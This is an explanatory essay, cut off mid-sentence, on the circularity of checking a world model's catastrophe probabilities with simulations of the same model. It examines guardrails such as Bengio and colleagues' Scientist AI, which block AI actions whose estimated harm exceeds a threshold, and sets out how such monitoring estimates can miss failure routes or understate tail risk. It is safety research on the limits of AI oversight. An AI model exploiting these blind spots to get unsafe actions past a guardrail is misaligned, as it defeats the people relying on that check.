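# The circularity of checking a world model's harm probabilities with its own simulations

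## What is a world model's harm probability, and how are very small ones computed?

A world model gives probabilities for what happens next in an environment, such as a road, a chemical plant or a video game, including what happens after a particular action. It is now usually a neural network trained on data. Because the action is an input, people can test it on the model before anyone tries it in the world. Some AI safety researchers want to use this as a safeguard, with a world model estimating how likely a proposed action is to end in disaster and software blocking the action if the estimate is too high. For the worst disasters, the acceptable probability is so small that nobody can check the estimate by waiting and counting accidents. The natural alternative is to check it by simulation, but the simulation usually runs on the same model that produced the estimate.

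Waymo (2026) describes a world model of the current kind, which the company developed for its driverless taxis. The model generates artificial camera images and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser light) and responds to driving inputs, so engineers can replay a recorded trip and see what might have happened if the car had driven on instead of yielding. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo reports that its model can produce scenes its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant. These are the company's own claims, and they concern what the model can generate on request. A prompt for a tornado yields one every time, so the result doesn't show how often a tornado would appear without the prompt. To get a probability from a model like this, someone has to run it unprompted many times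 from the same starting point and count the runs in which the event occurs.

The harm probability is the probability of a specified harmful event, given an action and a situation. The event must be defined precisely enough for a program to recognise and count it in simulated histories. An example is a collision above a stated speed within the next ten seconds.

A guardrail compares this number with a threshold. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. As a guardrail for another AI, it would work out the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed output violates at least one of them, and reject the output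 if that probability exceeds the threshold.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference. An earlier paper from the same group, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), tested several guardrails over 10,000 episodes of a toy game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, some of which can kill it. A guardrail that averaged its estimate over competing theories allowed no deaths when the threshold was low, but the agent died frequently when it was higher. The group's newest guardrail, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares acting with abstaining. It blocks an output when the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) exceed the log-odds under abstention by more than a set amount. If the probability of harm is one in a million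 when the system abstains and one in 100,000 when it acts, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds rise by about 2.3.

The threshold on harm probability has to be very low for catastrophes, because a guardrail passes many actions. If it passes a million actions a day, we should expect one catastrophe every 1,000 days even if each action has only a one-in-a-billion probability of causing one.

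### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate such a probability is to run the model many times and divide the number of disasters by the number of runs. This works well for common events and hopelessly for rare ones. If $\mu$ is the probability and $\varepsilon$ the relative error one will accept, the number of runs has to be about

$$N = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that, for a safety-critical system, estimating a probability of one in a billion with an error of 10% takes 100 billion runs. One would expect the event to occur in 100 of them. At a thousand runs a second, a computer would need more than three years to estimate the probability for one action in one situation.

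If we stop after a million runs without a disaster, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about three in a million. That limit is 3,000 times too high for a threshold of one in a billion.

Even much larger probabilities take many simulated runs to estimate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) puts the baseline failure rate for Go2, a four-legged robot, at about 3.6 in 10,000. At that rate, roughly 2,800 runs produce one failure on average, and 280,000 produce 100. The paper uses importance sampling instead. This is one of two families of rare-event simulation methods, which people have developed since the 1950s to estimate tiny probabilities with far fewer runs.

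### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the disaster common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Instead of drawing histories from the model's own distribution $p$, one draws them from an altered distribution $q$ in which disasters happen often. Each disaster then counts with a weight, the ratio of its probability under $p$ to its probability under $q$:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{harm}}(x_i)$$

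Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th simulated history, and the last factor is 1 if the history contains the harm and 0 otherwise. A harmful history that is a million times more likely under $q$ than under $p$ counts as one millionth of an occurrence.

Suppose, for example, that after a certain action a chemical plant explodes only if three safety valves all fail, and that in the model each valve fails independently with probability 0.001. The model's probability of an explosion is then 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. If we raise each valve's failure probability to one half, an explosion occurs in one run out of eight on average, and we weight each one by (0.001/0.5)³, which is 8 in a billion. We then expect 100 explosions in 800 runs. If we get 104, the estimate is 104 × 8 in a billion, divided by 800, which is 1.04 in a billion. With the original failure probabilities, we would need about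 100 billion runs to expect 100 explosions and get a similarly precise estimate.

The method works only if the altered distribution gives some probability to every history that ends in harm and has a positive probability in the model. If the engineer had forgotten to let the third valve fail, the estimate would be exactly zero, no matter how many simulations were run. A less obvious mistake is to favour only one route to a disaster that has several. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) warns that a common way of choosing the altered distribution can do worse than plain sampling in this case. A common precaution is to draw some samples from the model's original distribution, so that no route is left out.

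The main difficulty is choosing $q$ well. The ideal $q$ would draw only disasters, in proportion to their probability in the model, and every weight would then equal $\mu$. But constructing it requires knowing $\mu$, so practical methods approximate it in steps. In the cross-entropy method, on which Corso and colleagues build, the program runs a batch of simulations, ranks them by how close they came to failure, and shifts $q$ towards the worst of them. It repeats this with a stricter threshold for closeness each time, until the batch contains outright failures.

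A world model produces a history step by step, so the history's weight is a product of ratios, one for each step. The sampler doesn't have to change every probability. In a driving simulation, it might change only the probabilities of a pedestrian's movements and the sensor noise, and the others cancel out of each ratio. The numerator is then the model's own probability for that movement and noise. Importance sampling takes this probability as given. It comes from a disturbance model, which, according to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, people either write from expert knowledge or learn from real-world data.

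### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but changes which histories continue. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's unpublished work in the Manhattan Project, according to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), which applies it to simulated flows on a rotating planet. Physicists in the 1950s used it to study how particles pass through matter and how long molecules fold. It was then largely forgotten until the 1990s.

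Splitting needs a measure of how far a history has moved towards the disaster, and a ladder of levels on that measure. For a dam that might overflow, the measure could be the height of the water. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) lays out the procedure:

1. Start a number of histories from the same point and run them until each has either reached the first level or ended without reaching it.
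2. Drop the ones that ended. Copy each of the others several times.
3. Run the copies on from where they stand. They part ways because the model is random, and some of them reach the next level.
4. Repeat until the top level, which is the disaster itself.

The probability of the disaster is the product of the stage probabilities:

$$\mu = P(L_1)\times P(L_2 \mid L_1)\times \cdots \times P(L_n \mid L_{n-1})$$

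where $P(L_2 \mid L_1)$ is the probability of reaching level 2 for a history that has reached level 1. Each factor is much larger than the product, which is why, as *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) points out, each is much easier to estimate. If the dam has nine levels and one history in ten gets from each to the next, the product is one in a billion. A thousand histories at every stage give a rough answer for about 9,000 partial runs. The lower levels are also events that happen in real reservoirs, so real records could test those factors.

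Splitting suits learned models because it only requires stopping a simulation, copying its state and continuing from the copies, without writing down the probability of a whole history. Its drawback is that it relies on levels set by a measure of how close a simulation is to the disaster. If that measure misses how the disaster builds up in the model, splitting will drop the wrong histories.

Engineers have used both families on autonomous systems for some years. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) developed a method related to splitting that uses gradual barriers instead of hard levels. They tested it on two learned drivers in CarRacing, a simple racing game used for research. The drivers had nearly equal mean scores, 903 and 899, but one had a very bad race (a score of 150 or less) about 2.5 times in 100,000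 and the other just under once in 100,000. Plain sampling with the same number of simulated races could not distinguish the drivers at such low scores. By 2026 importance sampling had become a familiar tool for driving software and aircraft collision avoidance, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes.

### Model probability and real probability

Sinha and colleagues assumed that they knew the distribution from which the game draws its tracks, so that "all failures are in the modeled domain by definition". This is harmless in a game, because the drivers only ever face tracks that the program draws. It is a large assumption outside a game, and they warn that a gap between the simulated distribution and the real one could lead to overconfidence.

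The model probability of an event is its probability according to the model, which is what simulating the model estimates. The real probability is the event's probability in the world the model is meant to describe. In the plant with the three valves, the model probability of an explosion is one in a billion. Suppose that in the actual plant a power cut, with a probability of one in a million, disables all three valves at once. The real probability is then about a thousand times higher than the model probability, but the 800 runs still give an estimate of one in a billion.

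Engineers have long distinguished between two checks that correspond to these quantities. Verification checks that a computation gives the model's own answer correctly, and validation checks that this answer agrees with the world well enough for the intended use. The US Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001) treats them as related but distinct processes, alongside accreditation, the formal acceptance of a simulation for a given purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, sets separate requirements for each. Verification should catch the mistake if an engineer forgets to let the third valve fail. If the model leaves out the power cut, finding the mistake requires validation, because computing the weights carefully will not reveal it.

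A toy example from Sinha and colleagues shows that a controller proved safe under one assumption can fail when that assumption is changed slightly. Other researchers had proved that the controller always gets a simulated car up a hill from any starting position in a given range, provided that the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random push at the start, which the proof did not cover, and ran 50 million plain simulations to measure how often it failed. It failed in 1.6 out of 100,000 runs.

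Scientist AI has the same two gaps. The trained network approximates a posterior, meaning the probabilities a Bayesian reasoner would give to theories and events after seeing the data. More computation can bring the network closer to the posterior, but whether the posterior is close to the real probabilities depends on the data and the starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 safety result relative to the posterior, and they call the posterior's adequacy about real hazards "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

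Suppose a world model puts the harm probability of some action at one in a billion, well below the guardrail's threshold. A sceptic asks how anyone can know this, so engineers run importance sampling and then splitting on the model. Both methods give one in a billion to within a few per cent. How much more confident should the sceptic now be that the real probability is below the threshold? If the answer is "hardly at all", what kind of evidence would be better, and down to how small a probability would it work?

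## What does a rare-event simulation on the model establish?

The agreement between importance sampling and splitting should make the sceptic more confident that the model assigns a probability of one in a billion, but hardly more confident that the action is that safe. The two methods work quite differently, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that neither computation has gone badly wrong. But both take every probability they use from the model, so they would have agreed just as well if the model were wrong about the world.

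### The circularity argument

For a given action and starting situation, let $M$ be the world model, $\mu_M$ its probability of the harm, and $r$ the real probability. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A computer produces each simulated history $x_i$ from the model and a string of random numbers $u_i$. Nothing else goes in, so $x_i = f(M, u_i)$.
2. The random numbers come from a generator that has no connection to the plant or road that the model describes. Given the model, the histories therefore have the same distribution whether the real probability is one in a billion or one in ten: $P(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid M, r) = P(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid M)$.
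3. Evidence that is equally likely under every value of $r$ cannot favour one value over another. By Bayes' theorem, $P(r \mid M, x_1,\dots,x_N) = P(r \mid M)$.
4. The error of the simulated estimate $\hat{\mu}$ has two parts: $\hat{\mu} - r = (\hat{\mu} - \mu_M) + (\mu_M - r)$. More runs shrink the sampling error, $\hat{\mu} - \mu_M$. The number of runs does not appear in $\mu_M - r$ at all.
5. So a longer simulation makes us surer of the model probability and leaves our confidence in the model where it was.

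In the chemical plant with three valves, 800 runs estimate the model probability with a typical error of about 9%, and eight million runs would reduce the error to about 0.1%. Neither estimate would account for the power cut that the model leaves out.

The simulations are still useful. A neural network may estimate a harm probability in a single step, and simulation can reveal where that estimate differs from what the model implies when run forward moment by moment. Engineers can also study the simulated disasters to see how they come about in the model. And if the simulated probability is one in a thousand when the threshold is one in a billion, the guardrail should block the action. That probability may also be wrong, but then nobody has good grounds for thinking the action safe.

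Babuška and Oden (2006) argued in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that people can verify a computation with high confidence and that validation is the main bottleneck. But verification is harder than it seems when the events are very rare.

### Failures that the sampler never visits

An adaptive sampler searches for disasters and then concentrates on the ones it has found. It may miss others elsewhere in the model, and the error bar won't reflect the omission, because the program computes it only from the samples it drew. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a simple case in which a normally distributed quantity causes a disaster if it goes too high or too low, and the sampler's altered distribution covers only the high side.

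Suppose a model treats the pressure in a tank as normally distributed, and the tank fails if the pressure is 5 standard deviations above its mean or 4.5 below. The model's probability of failure is about 3.7 in a million, and more than nine tenths of that comes from low pressure. An engineer who thinks only of high pressure centres the altered distribution at 5 standard deviations above the mean. After 10,000 draws, she gets an estimate of about 0.29 in a million, with a reported error of around 2%, although the estimate is only about a thirteenth of the model's probability.

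Her method is still correct on average, because a draw that landed on the low side would carry a weight of more than $10^{15}$, which would make up for all the draws that missed. But the chance of any one draw landing there is about one in $10^{21}$, so in practice it will never happen.

Automatic methods can also make the engineer's mistake. Arief and colleagues tried the cross-entropy method on a two-dimensional test problem in which the failures cluster around two points. The method converged on only one of them. Its estimate of the failure probability was 50% too low, yet in some settings it reported a relative error of less than 1%. The researchers could see the mistake because they had designed the problem and knew where all the failures were.

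They had no such knowledge in their second experiment, which simulated a self-driving car following a human driver who speeds up and slows down at random. They suspected that the cross-entropy method was underestimating the crash probability there too, because a variant of their own method consistently gave higher estimates, but they couldn't be certain. They also warn that splitting can have a similar problem if the copied histories don't spread widely enough. Agreement between two methods is therefore less reassuring, because both may have concentrated on the same failures.

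Arief and colleagues' remedy is to aim for an upper bound. A classifier learns from trial runs to draw a boundary around a region that contains every failure, and importance sampling then estimates the probability of that larger region. The guarantee depends on the assumption that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That may be reasonable when the danger is a driver ahead braking harder and harder, but less obviously so for a system that can fail in a narrow band of conditions. Even when the assumption holds, the method bounds only the model probability. In the driving experiment, they simply assumed a normal distribution for the human driver's random actions.

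### The same limit in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians who write software for computing posteriors have a test with exactly this limit. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a value for the unknown quantity from the prior, which is the distribution that the statistician assumes before seeing any data.
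2. Use the model to simulate a data set in which the quantity has this value.
3. Run the software on the simulated data and draw, say, 99 samples from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the 99 samples are lower than the value from step 1.

The statistician repeats this many times and plots the counts. If the software is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, because the original value and the 99 samples all come from the same distribution given the data. If the plot isn't flat, its shape helps to locate the fault. Counts that pile up in the middle indicate posteriors that are too wide, and counts that pile up at both ends indicate posteriors that are too narrow.

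The test uses no real data. A hydrologist might model the highest flood of each year with a normal distribution, although floods on the actual river have a much heavier tail. Every simulated data set comes from a normal distribution, so correct software passes the test. But its estimate of the 1,000-year flood's height may be much too low when the hydrologist runs it on the real records. Talts and colleagues write that the calibration is "limited exclusively to the computational aspect of our analysis" and does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. To test the model's assumptions, they recommend studying how well it predicts data.

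*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds the word "checking" to the method's name because the method measures departures from calibration and does not produce it. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) use real observations to decide where to test the software, so that the check covers the values that remain plausible given those observations, but the test data still come from the model.

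Rare-event simulation on a world model tests the sampler in the same way that calibration checking tests inference software, by holding the model fixed and checking whether the program computes correctly with it. Calibration checking might even help show that Scientist AI's network is close to the posterior, but not that the posterior is close to the real probabilities.

### Cyclones over Miami

A study of a weather emulator includes both kinds of check, one against the model itself and one against a record of the world. The emulator, Nvidia's cBottle, generates snapshots of the global atmosphere for a given date, time of day and pattern of sea surface temperatures. *Climate in a Bottle* (2025) describes it as a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible atmosphere is left. It learned from a detailed climate simulation and from ERA5, a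 reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical weather model. Users can also choose a place for a tropical cyclone, and a classifier that recognises cyclones then pushes the process towards states with one there.

Guidance makes the model generate cyclones but doesn't give their probability. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues recover the probability with importance sampling in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026). They generate guided states and weight each one by the ratio of its probability density without guidance to its density with guidance. To get the two densities, they run each state back to noise under both versions of the model and add up the changes in density along the way.

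They used this to estimate how often cBottle generates a cyclone around Miami in September. They generated nearly 4,800 guided states and as many unguided ones, using sea surface temperatures from 1980 to 2018, and counted a cyclone whenever the classifier's confidence exceeded a threshold. At the strictest threshold, they detected 6 cyclones in the unguided states and 38 in the guided ones, and the relative error was 41% for plain sampling and 34% for importance sampling.

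The gain is small for six times as many detections because the weights vary a lot from one state to the next. The researchers estimate that a weighted sample took 33 times as much computing as a plain one. Drawing about 45% more plain samples would have reduced the error by the same amount. The researchers expect weighted sampling to compare more favourably for rarer events.

The internal check compares these two estimates, which both concern the same emulator and agreed to within two standard errors. It can catch serious sampling mistakes. Manshausen and colleagues apply guidance only during a short stretch of the noise removal, and they tested what happens without this restriction, using 704 states and a looser threshold. Plain sampling gave a cyclone probability of 0.017, and importance sampling with the short stretch gave 0.020. With guidance throughout, importance sampling gave 1.33,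 which is impossible for a probability. With weaker guidance throughout, it gave 0.00097, which looks reasonable but is about 17 times lower than the plain-sampling estimate. In both failed cases, a single state out of the 704 dominated the total.

The comparison with plain sampling was possible because these cyclones are not very rare. Even at the strictest threshold, about one in 800 unguided states contains such a cyclone. If the probability were one in a billion, nobody could run enough plain samples to discover that the importance-sampling estimate was 17 times too low.

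For the external check, Manshausen and colleagues ran the classifier on ERA5 for the same dates. The first version of their study used cBottle's raw trained parameters, and the emulator failed the check because it produced fewer cyclones than ERA5 at every threshold, with a wider gap at higher thresholds. Importance sampling and plain sampling still agreed with each other, but both estimates were too low, and drawing more samples from the emulator would have made them more precise without correcting the error. Manshausen and colleagues point out that guidance and importance sampling work equally well on a biased emulator and an unbiased one.

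The revised study uses parameters averaged over training, and the emulator now produces more cyclones. At the strictest threshold, ERA5 has 5 detections and the unguided emulator has 6. But the emulator's winds are still too weak. Winds near Miami exceed each tested speed, from 12 to 22 metres per second, more often in ERA5 than in the emulator.

The new agreement on cyclones is much weaker evidence than the first result. According to *Climate in a Bottle*, the ERA5 training data ran from 1980 to 2017, with 2018 held back, so 38 of the 39 Septembers in the comparison were training data. The first result is quite damaging because an emulator that fails this test can't reproduce how often cyclones occurred in the data it learned from. Passing doesn't show how the emulator would do in other years. The sample is also tiny, and because the states are six hours apart, one or two slow storms could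 account for all five detections in ERA5.

### The fuel gauge

Philosophers use the term "epistemic circularity" for relying on a source to show that the same source is reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined whether someone can justify a belief in this way. The best-known example comes from Jonathan Vogel, and Barnett retells it. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable and no other way to check how much fuel is in the tank. She sees that the gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and infers from the match that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

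Something has clearly gone wrong, since Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion with a stuck gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and they disagree about which step is wrong. This is a particular problem for reliabilists, who hold that a reliable source can give people knowledge even if they don't already know that it is reliable. According to Kallestrup's *Bootstrap and rollback*, Vogel and Stewart Cohen argue that, on this view, Roxanne could use this basic knowledge to learn that her gauge is reliable.

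An engineer who supports a model's harm probability by simulating the same model is in a worse position than Roxanne. If her gauge works, its readings change as the tank empties. A simulated history depends only on the model and the random numbers, so running a thousand simulations gives the engineer no new evidence about whether the model matches the world.

Philosophers do not reject all circular support of this kind. Alston described his own results as mixed but mostly optimistic. We can't check our senses as a whole without using them, but few people conclude that we should stop trusting them. A world model is different because the sceptic has raised a specific doubt about it and there are other sources to consult. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds no completely satisfactory solution to the general problem, but it says that a circular argument cannot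 restore a justification that such a doubt has defeated.

Barnett goes further and thinks it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. If he is right, a guardrail that uses a questionable model's figure of one in a billion already relies on the model too much, even before anyone runs a simulation.

### Learning from what the model implies

The third step of the circularity argument is strictly true only for someone who already knows everything the model implies, and nobody knows that about a large neural network. A simulation can reveal a consequence that no one had noticed, and people may be able to reject it using what they know about the world.

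When Manshausen and colleagues tested how cBottle responds to seas that are 2°C warmer everywhere, they found that the land in Antarctica became cooler, which they call unphysical. Running the model revealed this fact about it and gave them a reason to trust it less in a warmer climate.

Simulated events can pass such a test too. The researchers worried that guidance might produce patterns that satisfied the classifier without being real cyclones, so they ran a separate storm-tracking program on the guided states. The program found a storm near Miami in all 38 guided states that passed the strictest threshold, and in 92.6% of those where the classifier's confidence exceeded one half. This is some evidence that the emulator's cyclones have the right structure, but it doesn't establish how often they should occur.

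The objection is correct, and the conclusion of the argument needs a small amendment. Simulation can change our confidence in a model by producing histories that we can compare with knowledge from outside the model. Once we have seen what kinds of history it produces, more runs add very little.

This sort of review is also much better at finding absurd histories than missing ones. An engineer who looks through 100 simulated explosions at the chemical plant will find that three valves failed independently in every one. Her knowledge of plants may lead her to wonder what could disable all three together, and to think of the power cut. Looking through another 100 explosions won't help her think of it, because it isn't in any of them. Finding no fault should raise her confidence only to the extent that she would probably have noticed a fault if there had been one, and she may be unlikely to notice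 a missing mechanism.

### Does the argument condemn all modelling?

Every model leaves things out, so the argument might seem to count against all of them. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) came close to accepting that general conclusion. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, they argued that numerical models of natural systems cannot be verified or validated. By "verify" they meant establishing that a model is true, which is a stronger sense than engineers use. Verification in this sense would require a closed system, in which nothing outside the model can affect the outcome, and natural systems are never closed.

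They illustrate this with someone who says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she isn't at home, because her mother has died. Her statement of her intentions was true but incomplete, and in the terms used here, it had a missing mechanism.

Oreskes and colleagues also point out that a good fit to data doesn't show that a model is correct. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel each other unnoticed. When a numerical result matches an exact mathematical solution, they write, the match "entails nothing about the correspondence of either one to material reality". This is the circularity argument applied to a calculation that uses no random numbers.

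They still thought models were useful, mainly as heuristics, which fits the Antarctic example well. They also thought observations could confirm a model by degrees. The more numerous and varied the observations that agree with it, the more probable it is that the ideas behind it are sound. Other modellers have disagreed about how much to require of a model. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, cites authors who consider validation essential and others who consider it impossible. Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "validation", which in the engineers' sense requires much less than truth.

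The circularity argument doesn't support either side of this dispute. It rules out further runs of the model as evidence of the model's accuracy, but it still allows observations. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year or two she can tell whether it rains on about 30% of such days. Observations can justify trusting a world model's everyday predictions in the same way.

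Nobody can collect results like these for a probability of one in a billion. Almost all the observations come from ordinary conditions, and people have to extend their trust in the model from those conditions to ones that may never have occurred. Oreskes and colleagues, who had nuclear waste repositories in mind, warn that small errors in the input data may not affect the fit to historical records and yet produce significant deviations over much longer periods. For a catastrophe, the size of the possible deviation depends on how much two models that fit the ordinary data equally well can differ about the worst outcomes.

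## How wrong can a model that fits ordinary data be about a catastrophe?

Two models can be nearly indistinguishable on ordinary data and still give probabilities of a catastrophe that differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, because of how people measure fit.

Developers commonly score a probabilistic model by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever then happened. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and if it was 1%, the loss is 4.6. Even a forecaster who knew all the real probabilities would have some loss, because the outcomes are random. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that forecaster's:

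$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the real probability of outcome $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the model's. A divergence of 0.01 nats is small, about the same as that of a forecaster who calls a coin fair when it lands heads 57% of the time.

Now take a case with only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The model gives the catastrophe a probability $q$ of one in a billion, and its divergence from the truth is 0.01 nats. The real probability $r$ can then be as high as the solution of

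$$r\ln\frac{r}{q}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}=0.01,$$

which is about 0.0008, some 800,000 times the model's figure. Each catastrophe costs the model 13.6 nats more than it costs the forecaster who knows the truth. But it happens only once in about 1,250 cases, so it adds just 0.011 to the average. In all the other cases the model does slightly better than that forecaster, because it set aside almost no probability for a catastrophe that didn't come.

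A test set of 1,000 cases would contain no catastrophe about 45% of the time. When that happens, the wrong model scores better than the true probabilities would.

Improving the fit lowers the ceiling on the real probability only slowly. With a divergence of 0.001 nats, the real probability could still be about one in 10,000. To be sure it is at most twice the model's figure, we would need a divergence below about 0.4 billionths of a nat. Lowering the model's own estimate also makes little difference. If the model gave the catastrophe a probability of one in a trillion and the divergence were still 0.01 nats, the ceiling would fall only from 0.0008 to 0.0005. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) derives a similar result for the Jeffrey divergence, which is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. If a model's probabilities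 fall as a power of the event's severity, the worst-case probability within a given Jeffrey divergence falls only with the logarithm of the severity.

These are ceilings, and the real probability may be far below them. They also hold for a full world model, which predicts much more than whether there will be a catastrophe, because grouping the outcomes into two can never increase the divergence. Mistakes about other things would account for some of the 0.01 nats. In practice, the ceilings are hard to apply because a test set measures the model's loss but not its excess loss, since nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster would have done.

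### Would a different score help?

The log loss is one of many proper scoring rules, which are scores where no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that all proper scoring rules have a similar weakness. Suppose a forecast mixes the true distribution with a small share of one that has a much heavier tail. However small the share, the forecast's tail behaves like the heavier one far enough out. Yet as the share shrinks, the forecast's expected score approaches the true distribution's. Other researchers had already found this for a popular weather forecasting score, including versions that give extra weight to extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result and argues against using proper scoring rules to assess tails.

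The theorem is about the shape of the whole tail. For a single event with a fixed definition, such as an explosion within a day, the log loss will reveal a wrong probability, but only after enough explosions. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists both problems among its limitations. Models with close scores can have different tails, and even a suitable score can require large samples when the events are rare.

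*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) measures the distance between model and truth with the Kullback-Leibler divergence for ordinary probabilities, but with Rényi divergences for rare events. Some of these penalise a model much more for giving too little probability to something. If the closely related chi-squared divergence were 0.01 in the two-outcome case, the real probability could be at most about three in a million. That is a much tighter limit than the 0.0008 allowed by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01, though still about 3,000 times the model's figure.

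But someone has to know that the divergence is that small. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) assumes the true model lies in a neighbourhood of the approximate one and derives its bounds from the neighbourhood's size. Ordinary test data can't establish that size for a catastrophe, because the size depends mainly on how often the catastrophe really happens.

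### Counting cases without a catastrophe

The most direct evidence about a rare event is a long record without one. If the event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gave the bound of three in a million for a million simulated runs without a disaster, and it also applies to real trials. If the 1,000 test cases contain no catastrophe, they show only that its probability is below about 0.003.

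To support a claim of one in a billion, we would need three billion real trials without a catastrophe. A guardrail that passed a million actions a day would take about eight years to collect them. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability stays the same. But over eight years, the AI system behind the actions and the world in which it acts would both change many times.

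Because $3/n$ is only an upper bound, people can reasonably believe that the probability is far lower. For example, they can believe that three sound valves are unlikely to fail together without running three billion trials. But that belief comes from what they know about valves, and the absence of explosions adds little to it. Claims that a probability is one in a billion nearly always depend on this kind of reasoning, in which people measure how often each part fails and calculate the probability that the whole system fails.

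### Measuring the parts

In the chemical plant, engineers could test single valves thousands of times and then let the simulation combine the results. *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang and Lam, 2019) examines what happens when the measurements of the parts don't reach far enough into the extremes. The disaster it studies occurs when the sum of independent quantities with the same distribution exceeds a high limit, as when the claims on an insurer add up to more than it can pay. Huang and Lam used importance sampling and other efficient methods with enough samples to make the simulation error negligible, so the remaining error came from the inputs.

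They first removed the most extreme values from the input distribution, as if nobody had ever recorded them. When they removed the top 1%, the estimated probability of disaster was too low by more than a factor of ten in almost all cases.

When a disaster means that the total of many quantities gets too high, the model's error depends on how that happens. If the quantities follow a light-tailed distribution, such as a normal distribution, the total usually gets too high because many of them are somewhat larger than usual at the same time, and the data contain values of that size. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, one enormous value usually causes the disaster alone. If the data contain nothing that large, the simulation leaves out the main way the disaster happens, and Huang and Lam prove that under certain conditions the error is then almost as large as the disaster's probability.

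An engineer might draw the inputs from her recorded data. Huang and Lam tried this 100 times with fresh data from a heavy-tailed distribution. With 10,000 data points, every estimate was too low. With a million, 75 of the 100 estimates were still too low by a factor of more than 100,000.

The usual error bars did not reveal the problem either. The bootstrap measures uncertainty by resampling the data and repeating the estimate. In a heavy-tailed problem with a real probability of about 1.9 in 10 million, its 95% intervals contained that probability in only 2% of repetitions with a million data points and 4% with ten million. With 10,000 data points, 97 of the 100 intervals had zero width. For normally distributed inputs, the intervals contained the real probability at least 90% of the time, but they could be too wide to be useful. With 100 data points and a real probability of about four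 in a billion, the average interval was 0.077 wide.

Extreme value theory offers a partial remedy by letting an engineer fit a standard curve to the largest values and extend it beyond the data. Huang and Lam tested this on a problem with a true probability of 5.7 in 100 million. When they fitted the curve to the top 5% of values by maximum likelihood, the confidence intervals contained the true probability in 90% of repetitions with 10,000 data points, 27% with 100,000 and none with a million. The intervals missed more often because the curve was slightly wrong and more data narrowed them around the wrong answer. Fitting the curve to the top 0.5% worked much better, and the intervals contained the true probability in 97% of repetitions with a million data points. Huang and Lam acknowledge that better fitting methods exist, but an engineer still has to choose the cut-off without knowing the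 true probability and assume that nothing new happens beyond the largest value on record.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these errors could be present in a calculation that looks sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for them. When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, they argue, it really gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ is the soundness of the argument, then

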